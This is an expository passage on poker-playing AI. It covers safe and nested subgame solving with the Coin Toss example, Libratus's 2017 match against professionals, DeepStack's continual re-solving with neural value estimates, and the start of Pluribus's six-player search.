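Lisý and Bowling had traced the losses of competition bots to how they grouped hands and translated bets. A program can avoid both by computing a new strategy from the real position during play. Claudico had done so on the river, but its solver assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint until then, and it didn't solve again when the opponent bet. Brown and Sandholm worked out how to solve a position without that assumption and how to solve again after every bet, and they used these methods in Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus. In January 2017 Libratus beat four professionals by 147 mbb/h.

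### Coin Toss

When a player holds private information, as in poker, the right strategy in one position can depend on positions the players never reached. In *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm explain why this makes poker harder than chess, where a player can work out the best answer to the Queen's Gambit without knowing anything about the Sicilian Defence. They illustrate the dependence with a small game called Coin Toss.

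A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling earns player 1 an average of $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses an average of $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 may also forfeit, which gives player 1 $1, so a sensible player 2 never does. The game is zero-sum.

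If player 2 guesses Heads with probability *q* and never forfeits, playing on is worth 1 − 2*q* dollars to player 1 with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. At *q* = 1/4 these values are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling, so player 1 averages zero whatever they do. Player 2 can't do better, because player 1 can always sell and average zero. For any other *q*, player 1's best response averages the difference between *q* and 1/4 in dollars. For example, if player 2 always guesses Heads, player 1 sells heads for $0.50 and plays on with tails for $1, an average of $0.75.

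How often player 2 should guess Heads depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling the coin. The payoffs for guessing are symmetrical, so someone who looked only at them would guess each side half the time, which loses $0.25 a game. Player 1 can already make $0.50 by selling heads, so player 2 has to guard mainly against tails and should guess Heads only 25% of the time. If tails sold for $0.50 and selling heads cost $0.50, player 2 should guess Heads 75% of the time, although the payoffs for guessing would be the same.

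Similarly, in poker, how often a player should call a bet on the turn depends on which hands the bettor would have brought that far, and that depends on what those hands could have earned earlier by folding or betting a different amount.

### Unsafe solving and the opt-out

Brown and Sandholm give the game a deliberately poor blueprint, in which player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 then guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Against this strategy, playing on is worth nothing with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, which earns $0.50 a game.

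Suppose player 2 uses unsafe solving to improve the guess when player 1 plays on. Unsafe solving assumes that player 1 follows the blueprint. By Bayes' rule, the coin then shows heads with probability 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25), or 60%, so player 2 should always guess heads. This earns player 2 an average of $0.20 per guess if player 1 does follow the blueprint. But if player 1 plays on only with tails, player 1 earns an average of $0.75 a game, compared with at most $0.50 against the blueprint.

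Safe solving removes the assumption by letting player 1 opt out. Resolving, a method that Burch, Johanson and Bowling published in 2014, builds a slightly larger game around the position. Chance deals player 1 heads or tails with the probabilities that would apply if player 1 had tried to reach the position, which are even in Coin Toss. Player 1 then either enters the position or takes a fixed payoff, equal to what player 1 would earn there with that side of the coin by playing a best response to player 2's blueprint strategy. In that game, the payoffs are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails.

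Player 2 now needs a strategy that gives player 1 no reason to enter with either side. Always guessing Heads fails, because player 1 would opt out with heads and enter with tails to win $1. Guessing Heads between 50% and 75% of the time works. The blueprint also works, even with its forfeits, so Resolving can never make player 2 worse off but may not help either. Resolving was originally meant to save memory, by letting a program store only the payoffs and reconstruct the strategy when needed.

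### Margins and gifts

To make the solver look for an improvement, researchers measure a margin for each private state (a side of the coin, or a hand in poker). The margin is the opt-out payoff minus what the opponent could earn by entering. Resolving requires only that no margin is negative. Maxmargin, a 2016 method, makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss the margins are 2*q* − 1 for heads and 1.5 − 2*q* for tails. Both equal $0.25 at *q* = 5/8, where a best response earns $0.375 a game instead of $0.50.

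Maxmargin still does not account for the option to sell. In the blueprint, player 1 earns nothing by playing on with heads but could have sold for $0.50. Brown and Sandholm call such a loss a gift. Player 2 can let the value of entering with heads rise by up to $0.50, because selling would remain at least as good, and use that freedom to defend better against tails. Raising the opt-out payoff for heads from 0 to $0.50 changes its margin to 2*q* − 0.5. The margins for heads and tails are then equal at *q* = 1/2, where a best response earns only $0.25.

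Brown and Sandholm's report on the match in *Science*, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, uses the example of a seven and a two of different suits, which is considered the worst starting hand and should be folded at once. Earlier safe methods protected against that hand as carefully as any other. With gifts, the solver can let it do slightly better in a later position, as long as playing it that far remains a mistake, and concentrate on hands that the opponent might actually have. In Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Sandholm explained that if a human's mistake costs $372, the program can afford to lose up to $372 and still be ahead.

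A program can't give back the same gift twice, however. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing positions. If player 2 solves only one of them, it can let player 1 earn $1 with heads there, which averages $0.50 over both. If it did this in both, playing on with heads would be worth $1, more than selling. Each position can therefore give back only $0.50. The gift may also shrink, because player 2 would solve the selling position too if player 1 chose it, which might cut its value for heads from $0.50 to $0.25. The method with the full guarantee therefore uses a lower bound on each gift.

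Hold'em has 1,755 distinct flops, so this caution leaves only a small share of each gift for each flop. Multiplying gifts by 1,755 gave up part of the guarantee and usually lowered exploitability. In one experiment the best multiplier was about 1,000, and a multiplier of 100,000 gave worse results than ignoring gifts.

### Estimates instead of a full guarantee

The remaining error in Coin Toss comes from the opt-out payoffs, which are what player 1 earns against a bad strategy. The payoff for tails is $0.50, but in equilibrium playing on with tails is worth −$0.50. If player 2 used the equilibrium values, $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, only the correct strategy would satisfy both limits.

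| How player 2 chooses a strategy after player 1 plays on | Probability of guessing Heads | What a best response earns per game |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Resolving, without forfeits | Anything from 50% to 75% | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the gift | 50% | $0.25 |
| Opt-out payoffs equal to equilibrium values | 25% | $0 |

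Nobody has the equilibrium values for hold'em, but a program can estimate them. Brown and Sandholm estimate each hand's value from the blueprint's simplified game, assuming the opponent plays as well as that game allows. They have some reason to trust these estimates, since in their simplified two-round game the estimated value of the worse seat was within 2 mbb/h of the true value, although the strategy for that seat had an exploitability of 75 mbb/h.

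Using estimates replaces the guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint with one that depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the program uses Maxmargin and no estimate is off by more than Δ, its exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the best strategy it could reach by changing only the positions it solves. This is a much better guarantee than the old one if the estimates are accurate, but it is useless if they are bad.

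Safe solving can also rely too heavily on exact estimates. Suppose the opponent has two possible hands, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy lowers these to 0.99 and 9.99, and another changes them to 1.01 and 0. Resolving and Maxmargin both choose the first because the second has a negative margin, even though the second is clearly better if the estimates may be slightly off. To address this, Brown and Sandholm treat each payoff as a random quantity centred on the estimate.

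They first tested these methods on the loss from grouping hands, which is unrelated to bet sizes. Both players could use only the bets in the blueprint. The program followed the blueprint until the last betting round of a shortened hold'em game, then solved that round with every hand treated separately.

| Exploitability, mbb/h | Two rounds, 200 groups of hands | Two rounds, 30,000 groups | Three rounds, 20,000 groups |
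|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Resolving with estimates, gifts and random payoffs | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did surprisingly well in most of the tests, often better than the strictly safe methods. But it made one strategy almost ten times as exploitable, and this happened with the finest grouping, where the blueprint was best, so a good blueprint does not prevent the problem. The combined method in the last row lowered exploitability in every game, by a factor of more than four in these three.

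### Replying to the actual bet

The blueprint contains no strategy for the position after an off-tree bet. Brown and Sandholm handle this by building that position and solving it immediately.

The program starts a new subgame immediately after the off-tree bet, using the real pot and stacks. It works out the probability of each of its own hands from its play so far. For each hand the opponent could hold, it sets an opt-out payoff equal to the most that hand could have earned with any action in the blueprint's simplified game. The program solves this subgame, plays the solution, and adds it to the blueprint, which now includes the new bet. In nested subgame solving, the program repeats this process from the updated blueprint each time the opponent makes another off-tree bet.

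The clairvoyance game from which Ganzfried and Sandholm derived their mapping illustrates the opt-out payoffs. On the river, the pot is $1,000 and each player has $1,000 left. The opponent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the blueprint includes a check, a bet of $500 and a bet of $1,000. The program calls the $500 bet two thirds of the time and the $1,000 bet half the time. With the unbeatable hand, the opponent earns the most by betting $1,000, which gives an opt-out payoff of $1,500 on average, including the pot. The opt-out payoff with the worthless hand is zero, because every action earns nothing on average.

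The opponent bets $750. If the program calls with probability *c*, the unbeatable hand earns 1,000 + 750*c*, which is at most $1,500 if *c* is at most 2/3. The worthless hand earns 1,000(1 − *c*) − 750*c*, which is zero or less if *c* is at least 4/7. Neither hand therefore gains from the unusual size at any calling rate between 57.1% and 66.7%. Maxmargin picks 60%, which leaves each hand $50 worse off than its best alternative.

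With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the program calls 57.1% of the time here, so translation does as well as solving on the last betting round. The advantage of solving comes earlier in the hand. If the program calls the same bet on the flop, it continues with a plan for the wrong pot size under translation, while the solved subgame already includes the later rounds with the actual pot.

Brown and Sandholm's inexpensive method solves only the part of the game that follows the off-tree bet. Their expensive method goes back to the decision before the bet, adds the bet to the options there, and solves everything that follows, including the opponent's other choices. The earlier the bet comes, the more computation this takes. If the bet is the first action of a hand, the method has to solve the entire game again.

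Unsafe solving has to use the expensive form because it needs the opponent's range after the bet. The blueprint can't provide that range, since it doesn't specify how often each hand would bet $750. The solver instead starts from the decision before the bet and computes which hands would choose that size. The inexpensive form doesn't need the range, because the opt-out payoffs apply to each hand separately, however likely the hand is.

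To keep the full guarantee after an off-tree bet, the program would need an existing reply to compare with the new one. It could get that reply by translation and then compute the opponent's best response to it. Brown and Sandholm rejected this approach as slow and probably ineffective, because a highly exploitable reply sets a low standard. They used the estimates instead, so *Science*'s description of nested solving as having "a provable safety guarantee" refers to the bound that depends on Δ.

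### Translation and solving compared

Brown and Sandholm measured the gain from nested solving in flop hold'em, which ends after the second betting round. Players could check or bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, with at most one bet before the flop and three on it. One player's blueprint came from a version of the game without the 0.75 bet, while the other player could use all three sizes. When the second player bet 0.75 times the pot, the first either translated the bet or solved the rest of the hand. The new solution also left out later 0.75-pot bets, so the first player had to solve again if another one came.

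| Reply to a bet of 0.75 pots | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic mapping | 1,465 mbb/h |
| Resolving | 150.2 mbb/h |
| Maxmargin with gifts, expensive form | 149.2 mbb/h |
| Unsafe solving, expensive form | 148.3 mbb/h |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 mbb/h |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 119.1 mbb/h |

Neither blueprint grouped hands, so none of these losses comes from card abstraction. Part of each may arise because the first player can't make the 0.75 bet. That part can't exceed the 119 mbb/h in the last row, since all six strategies have the same restriction. At least 1,346 of the 1,465 mbb/h must therefore come from how the program handled the opponent's bet. The best method cut exploitability by a factor of twelve, and the weakest by a factor of almost ten.

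The size of the translation loss is striking because the missing bet lay between two known sizes that were close together. The mapping gives almost ideal calling rates for that bet in a game with one round, but adding a second round was enough to produce the loss.

The test also favoured solving. The hands were not grouped, so the estimates were probably very accurate, as Brown and Sandholm acknowledge when explaining why they left out the random payoffs. The blueprint's ranges were similarly reliable, which may be why unsafe solving did well. In full hold'em the blueprint is much rougher, and the solver has seconds to run instead of as long as it needs. Nobody has run the same comparison there.

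### How Libratus combined the blueprint and the solver

Libratus's blueprint reduced the game's 10^161 decision points to about 10^12. It was most detailed on the first two betting rounds, where it treated every hand separately. On the last two rounds, it sorted the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Libratus used this coarser part of the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth, never to choose an action.

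In the first two rounds, Libratus still translated off-tree bets to a nearby size. To keep the errors small, its designers included many sizes in the simplified game. An optimization algorithm chose the sizes for the first few actions of a hand, and most of the others were the bets that earlier competition programs made most often. Brown and Sandholm write in *Libratus* that the simplified game had more bet sizes for the opponent than for the program. This was meant to reduce translation error, which arises only when the opponent's bet size is missing.

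Solving began on the turn at the latest, or earlier if no further bets were possible. From then on, Libratus built a new subgame each time the opponent bet. It did not group any hands in these subgames, so it could choose its bluffs by the cards they blocked, which Claudico's solver could not do. Each game used 50 machines of the Bridges supercomputer in Pittsburgh. The blueprint took about 6 million core hours to compute, and the solving took about 3 million.

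Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, calls the solver "totally safe", meaning no worse than the blueprint. But according to a note in the *Science* paper, Libratus used unsafe solving when it first reached the turn, because this needs less stored information and often performs well. It used safe solving for every decision after that. The later solutions built on the first, so a mistake in the assumed ranges at the start of the turn could carry through to the river.

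Libratus also made its own bet sizes harder to predict. At the first solve of each hand, it raised or lowered all of them by a random percentage of up to 8%, and kept the adjusted sizes for the rest of the hand. An opponent who had studied the reply to a half-pot bet might next face a bet of 0.47 or 0.53 of the pot. The range of sizes was also unusual, from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot by Sandholm's account.

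Before the match, Brown and Sandholm played several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 computer competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 mbb/h |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed on the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 mbb/h |
| Solving, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 had in its own simplified game | 59 ± 28 mbb/h |
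| Solving, with Libratus's full range of sizes | 63 ± 28 mbb/h |

Subgame solving raised the win rate far more than a better blueprint did. The last two rows differ only in whether Baby Tartanian8 faced off-tree bets, which it handled by translation. Those bets gained Libratus 4 mbb/h, much less than the margin of error. As in the Alberta experiments, translation did little harm against an opponent that wasn't trying to exploit it.

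### Adding sizes overnight

Libratus still translated bets early in a hand, so professionals could look for gaps there. Its third component closed the gaps they found.

After each day's play, Libratus ranked the opponents' bet sizes by frequency and by distance from the nearest size in the blueprint. It chose three, usually the most it could handle in 24 hours, and spent the night computing a strategy for each, much as the solver did during a hand. If a calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the result to the blueprint and used it whenever an opponent made that bet or one close to it. According to *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017), the largest gaps sometimes took more than one night.

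In an example Brown gave Pempus, the blueprint had replies to opening raises of 2, 2.5 and 3 big blinds. If the humans opened to 2.75, Libratus treated the raise as 3 until it had trained overnight on the exact size.

The error here is small. The player in the big blind needs to win 31.8% of the time to call a raise to 275 chips if there is no more betting, and 33.3% to call a raise to 300. A raise to 275 puts in 225 more chips to win the 150 in the blinds, so it breaks even as a pure bluff if the big blind continues with 40% of hands, compared with 37.5% for a raise to 300. If Libratus continued with only 37.5% against 275, each raise to 275 with a worthless hand would gain about 9 chips, or 94 mbb, compared with folding. An opponent could make this raise on every other hand of the 120,000-hand match.

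Brown admitted that his team had known about weaknesses against certain opening sizes and had expected them not to matter, but they turned out to be "a fairly substantial hole". He also said that the program added bet sizes for both the first round and the flop, while the *Science* paper mentions only the first round.

Libratus computed an equilibrium reply to the new size, which works against any opponent. Earlier learning programs, such as Alberta's 2009 entry, looked for mistakes in an individual opponent's strategy and attacked them, which leaves the attacker open to a counterattack. Libratus made one partial exception. For some sizes, the overnight calculation assumed that the opponent would always use that size, an approach Brown and Sandholm describe as riskier and possibly exploitative. Libratus used those replies only against opponents who did bet that amount most of the time.

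### The professionals' search for weak sizes

The match ran for 20 days in January 2017 at the same Pittsburgh casino as Claudico's. Jason Les and Dong Kim returned, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. The four shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest was split according to how far each player finished ahead of the lowest scorer.

The human players could study the day's hands each night, and they looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. Libratus led for the first three days, but by the end of the sixth the humans had cut the lead to about $50,000 in chips. Their records seemed to show that the program was weak against a reraise of one particular size before the flop, so that night they agreed to reraise with almost every hand. Brown later put the figure at 80%. The plan failed badly, and they lost ground from then on, though Les and Kim told Engadget that they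 had also been unlucky.

According to Brown, Libratus had no weakness at that size, and the pattern the professionals had seen in a few thousand hands was only chance. The weakness at certain opening sizes was real, but Libratus had been closing it at night. Kim likewise told Aupperlee that whenever the team thought it had found a hole, either the hole had never existed or the program had patched it by the next day. He said they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day".

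They also lacked the software that displays an opponent's statistics during online play. McAulay said that without it they couldn't tell whether the program was really folding less, and usually stuck with a plan until they could check the records that evening. Some wrongly suspected that it played differently against each of them or was adapting to their styles.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* also reports that the humans became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on. Sandholm took this as an attempt to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus solved its positions. The early rounds were also the only ones in which Libratus still translated their bets.

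### The result

Libratus won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, or 14.7 chips per hand (147 mbb/h). It beat each professional individually. Brown and Sandholm give a probability of 0.0002 for a result this extreme by chance, if the hands are treated as independent. That implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h, so the true advantage was probably between 70 and 225 mbb/h.

The same figure gives a standard error of about 73 mbb/h, or 260,000 chips, for the first six days (36,000 hands at the average pace). At its final rate, Libratus would have been about 530,000 chips ahead by then instead of 50,000, a shortfall of a little under two standard errors. The shortfall could reflect the real gaps in the opening sizes, as Brown believed, but luck could account for most of it. Libratus played the whole match with its overnight program running, so the program's contribution can't be determined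 from the score.

Brown had expected Libratus to win narrowly because in testing it had beaten Claudico by 100 to 120 mbb/h, only slightly more than the professionals had in 2015. He later concluded that he had underestimated how much of the professionals' margin came from finding Claudico's weaknesses. Libratus had beaten Claudico without searching for weaknesses, and it had few that the professionals could exploit.

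No one knows how far Libratus was from an equilibrium. Brown guessed that a perfect player might beat it by 150 mbb/h, with a possible range of 50 to 500, and thought that most of the remaining improvement would come from better bet sizes. On the first two rounds, Libratus still depended on having a size close to the opponent's bet. DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues developed at the same time, removed that dependence by solving at every decision.

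## DeepStack and continual re-solving, 2017

DeepStack stores no strategy. Each time it has to act, it solves the current position using the actual pot, stacks and shared cards, plays one action from the solution and discards the rest. Moravčík and colleagues, at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, call this continual re-solving. They published the method in *Science* in March 2017, shortly after the Libratus match, but DeepStack had finished its own games against professionals in December 2016.

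### Two lists instead of a blueprint

From one decision to the next, DeepStack keeps its own range and the opponent's counterfactual value for each possible hand. A hand's counterfactual value is what the opponent would win on average with it if they played to reach the current position. These values serve as the opt-out payoffs, so the new strategy should not let the opponent earn more with any hand than its listed value. DeepStack uses the Resolving method, which did better than Maxmargin in early tests.

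At the start of a hand, every pair of hole cards in DeepStack's range is equally likely, and the opponent's values come from solving the opening position. Three rules then update the range and the values.

| Event | DeepStack's range | The opponent's values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Multiply each hand's probability by how often the solution takes that action with it, then rescale | Take the values that the solution gives after that action |
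| A new shared card appears | Remove hands that contain the card | Take the values that the last solution gives for that card |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

Suppose DeepStack's range is 20% strong hands and 80% weak ones, and its solution is to bet every strong hand and a quarter of the weak ones. After it bets, its range is half strong and half weak.

Because of the last rule, DeepStack never has to translate a bet. Its range depends only on its own actions, so the size of the opponent's bet can't distort it. The opponent's values don't need adjusting for the size either, because each one already reflects the best action available with that hand. Whatever the opponent bets, DeepStack only has to find a reply that keeps each of the opponent's hands at or below its value.

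Another version of the clairvoyance game has a pot of $1,000 and $3,000 left in each stack. The opponent is again equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. In equilibrium, DeepStack calls an all-in bet a quarter of the time. Counting the pot as winnings, the unbeatable hand is worth $1,750 to the opponent and the worthless one nothing.

If the opponent bets $1,500, a size missing from DeepStack's calculation, any calling rate from 40% to 50% keeps both hands within these values.

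### When the values are too low

This reasoning fails if the calculation omitted the opponent's best bet. Suppose DeepStack had considered only a pot-sized bet in the same position and so valued the unbeatable hand at $1,500. If the opponent then goes all-in, DeepStack must call at most a sixth of the time to limit the unbeatable hand to $1,500, but at least a quarter of the time to stop the worthless hand from profiting, so it cannot do both.

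DeepStack can still call a quarter of the time, which is correct. The error is in its earlier decisions, which assumed that the opponent's hands would be worth $750 on average on this river, when they were worth $875. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, identify this as the only remaining source of error from off-tree bets, and consider it harmless in practice if the calculation includes a few good sizes.

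Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, adds that the third rule is sound if the listed values are what the opponent would earn with a best response. DeepStack instead uses the values from its solver's self-play, in which the opponent plays slightly worse than a best response and has only a few bet sizes. In small games, self-play values still generally produced less exploitable strategies than best-response values did. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that the slightly low values offset the small amount that each inexact solution gives away.

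DeepStack doesn't have to track the opponent's range, because the opponent takes the opt-out payoff with any hand that would earn less by playing on, which removes that hand from the calculation. But to save time at its first decision in a round, DeepStack starts from an estimate of the range. If it is first to act, the solver forces the opponent to play on 90% of the time with a hand drawn from that estimate. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong. Libratus makes a similar compromise by using unsafe solving at the start of the turn.

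### Values from a neural network

Solving to the end of the hand is impractical before the turn, so on the first two rounds DeepStack looks ahead only until the next shared cards appear. A neural network estimates what each hand is worth at that point. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) cites DeepStack for this depth-limited solving.

A chess program can assign one value to a position, but the value of a poker hand also depends on both players' ranges, since a medium hand is worth much more against an opponent who often bluffs. The solver changes its strategies on every iteration, which changes the ranges, so it has to query the network each time. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that value functions that depend on ranges therefore take more computation to train and use.

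The network's inputs are both players' ranges and the pot as a fraction of the stacks. The ranges are sorted into 1,000 groups of similar hands according to the shared cards. The network has seven hidden layers of 500 units and outputs a value for every hand as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts the values so that one player's expected gain equals the other's loss. DeepStack groups hands only to estimate values beyond its lookahead, and treats each of its own hands separately when it chooses an action.

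Moravčík and colleagues trained one network for the turn and another for the flop. For the turn network, they generated 10 million random positions and solved each to the end of the hand, which took more than 175 years of processor time. They then generated a million flop positions and solved those, using the turn network to estimate the values of later positions. A third network speeds up the first betting round.

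The DeepStack researchers chose the pot size for each training position by picking one of five bands with equal probability and then a whole number within it. The top band ran from 6,000 to 19,950 chips, so a fifth of the positions had very large pots. To create a range, they ranked the hands by strength, split them into a stronger and a weaker half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until they reached single hands. In about a fifth of the ranges, either the stronger or the weaker half has more than 90% of the probability.

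This variety matters because unusual bets lead to unusual pots and ranges. A blueprint may have no position with a pot of 2,660 chips, for example, but the network takes the exact pot size as input. The solver also produces unusual ranges in its early iterations, even when its final strategy is ordinary.

The network still has to generalize from similar cases. Among the million flop positions used for training, each exact pot size in the top band appeared only about 14 times, with random cards and ranges. The flop network's average loss, a measure of its errors, was 0.008 on the training positions and 0.034 on new ones, which suggests it had too few examples.

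The training positions included the pot sizes that unusual earlier bets create, but Moravčík and colleagues solved those positions with only pot-sized and all-in bets. The network's values therefore don't account for unusual bets later in the hand.

### The error bound and the shortcut that breaks it

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the value function's error is less than ε and the solver runs for *T* iterations at each decision, the strategy's exploitability is less than

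*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. Four times as many iterations halve the second term, but only a more accurate network reduces the first. A more detailed version of the theorem shows how errors accumulate. After *d* re-solves, the bound is (*d* + 1)*k*/√*T* + (2*d* + 1)*j*ε, with *k* and *j* again constants, so each decision adds to both terms. The paper gives no values for the constants in hold'em, so the bound doesn't provide a figure in mbb/h.

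The theorem also doesn't cover DeepStack as it played, because the theorem requires the solver to consider every legal bet, which would mean up to 10^17 decision points at the start of a hand. DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes and all-in, which reduces the calculation to about 10^7 decision points that one consumer graphics card can solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold with this shortcut.

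The DeepStack team tested how many bet sizes the solver needs by solving 100 random river positions with different sets of bets and comparing the resulting values with a more accurate solution. That reference solution used nine sizes, from the minimum bet to ten times the pot and all-in, and ran for 4,000 iterations, while the others ran for 1,000.

| Bet sizes in the calculation | Relative size of the calculation | Total error over all hands |
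|---|---|---|
| All nine | 555 | 18.1 mbb |
| Half, pot, double, all-in | 360 | 21.0 mbb |
| Pot, all-in | 61 | 25.5 mbb |
| Pot, double, all-in | 204 | 27.7 mbb |
| Half, pot, all-in | 126 | 41.4 mbb |
| Half, all-in | 100 | 58.2 mbb |
| Double, all-in | 48 | 64.8 mbb |

A pot-sized bet and all-in come close to the full set at about a ninth of the size. Adding a half-pot bet increased the error, another case in which a finer model gave a worse answer. The test is limited to the river, where no later rounds can magnify a mistake, and it measures errors in the values rather than how much an opponent could win from them.

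### The study with professionals

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries over the internet between November 7 and December 12, 2016. Moravčík and colleagues recruited them through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. The top three players received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h (95% confidence interval). To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers also used AIVAT, which estimates how much each card and each of DeepStack's random choices changed the expected result, then subtracts those changes. Because these changes average out to zero, the adjustment doesn't favour either side. The adjusted win rate was 486 ± 40 mbb/h.

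The adjustment matters most for individual players. Martin Sturc, who finished first, won 515 mbb/h from DeepStack over 3,000 hands, but his adjusted result is a loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/h. He was the only one of the 11 players to complete 3,000 hands whose loss was not statistically significant.

Those 11 players played 33,000 of the hands and lost an average of 394 mbb/h. The other 22 played 11,852 hands in total, and 17 of them played fewer than 1,000 each. Weighted by hands, the adjusted results of these 22 players average a loss of about 742 mbb/h, almost as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. The overall figure therefore includes many players who gave up early and did badly, so 394 mbb/h is a better estimate of DeepStack's advantage over those who persisted.

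Even that figure is weak evidence of how DeepStack would have done against the strongest players. Libratus won only 147 mbb/h, but against four specialists in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists, and that nobody had shown it to beat the best earlier programs. They do credit it with answering off-tree bets in real time in every round, which Libratus couldn't do. Zarick and colleagues studied the published hands and found that many of the human players strayed far from sound strategy. In December 2017, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) still reported that DeepStack had not faced top professionals, although it came from the rival team's university.

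The professionals could bet any amount, but each had only 3,000 hands to find weaknesses, compared with 30,000 per player in the Libratus match. They also played separately, while Libratus's opponents worked as a team.

### Local best response finds nothing

The local best response attacker tests off-tree bets more directly because it can try many sizes. The table lists its winnings in mbb/h.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
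|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 721 | −424 | −428 ± 87 |
| Also pot and all-in, on the turn and river | 3,852 | −536 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 sizes, on the turn and river | 4,675 | 2,403 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 sizes, on the flop only | 983 | 1,008 | −602 ± 214 |

Full Cards is the most useful comparison here because neither program groups hands when choosing its actions. Full Cards lost only when it had to translate bets. DeepStack's calculations also omitted most of the 56 sizes, yet the attacker did no better when it could use them. The last row is a test on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its network.

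Moravčík and colleagues then changed the bet sizes that DeepStack considered for its own next action. The attacker lost 479 mbb/h when DeepStack could bet only the pot or all-in, 383 with the default sizes, and 406 with bets of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the pot, plus all-in. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 200, so the test can't rank the three sets. The opposing bets in the solver stayed the same, so the test also doesn't show which of those the solver needs.

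The test rules out the kind of large, easily found loss that translation caused in Full Cards, but none of these results shows that DeepStack is close to an equilibrium. Lisý and Bowling had found with Full Cards that the attacker can lose to a bot that a best response would beat, so DeepStack may still have a real weakness. Researchers still use the attack, but *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) gives it only pot-sized and all-in bets, so that version wouldn't reveal a weakness against unusual sizes.

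### A rebuilt DeepStack against Slumbot

Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack from its published description and supplied the missing comparison with another program. Their version won 536 mbb/h against a local best response attacker that could only fold or call, slightly more than the original had won. But it lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. Slumbot plays entirely from a stored strategy, and its 2016 version had lost heavily to the local best response attacker.

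The standard error of the loss was 40 mbb/h, so the two programs may have been about equal. The copy also wasn't exact. When solving the turn, it used a network to value the river, whereas the original solved the river with grouped hands. Still, the result shows that a program can resist this attack without being stronger in an ordinary match, where Slumbot did not try to exploit its opponent.

The same researchers then built Supremus, which keeps DeepStack's method and network design. They trained the flop network on five million positions instead of one million, doubled the number of positions for the turn network and added a river network. The flop network's loss on new positions fell to 0.011. They also gave the solver more bet sizes, including six besides all-in for the first action, and made it more than six times faster. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/h, with a standard error of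 44. The match tested all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much of the 239 mbb/h improvement came from the additional bet sizes.

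## Pluribus and search with six players, 2019

Libratus and DeepStack were built to play against one opponent. In 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Its designers, Brown and Sandholm, gave up the theoretical guarantees of equilibrium play and used a form of subgame solving, which they call search, that needs much less computation and can stop looking ahead before the end of a hand. Pluribus answers most off-tree bets by searching, but it still rounds some in the first betting round.

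### Why five opponents are harder

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses the Lemonade Stand Game to show how equilibrium play can fail with more than two players. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose three players on a clock face each work out an equilibrium alone. One finds 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and takes 12, another finds 1, 5 and 9 and takes 5, and the last finds 2, 6 and 10 and takes 6. Each has played part of an equilibrium, but two of them end up side by side at 5 and 6. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

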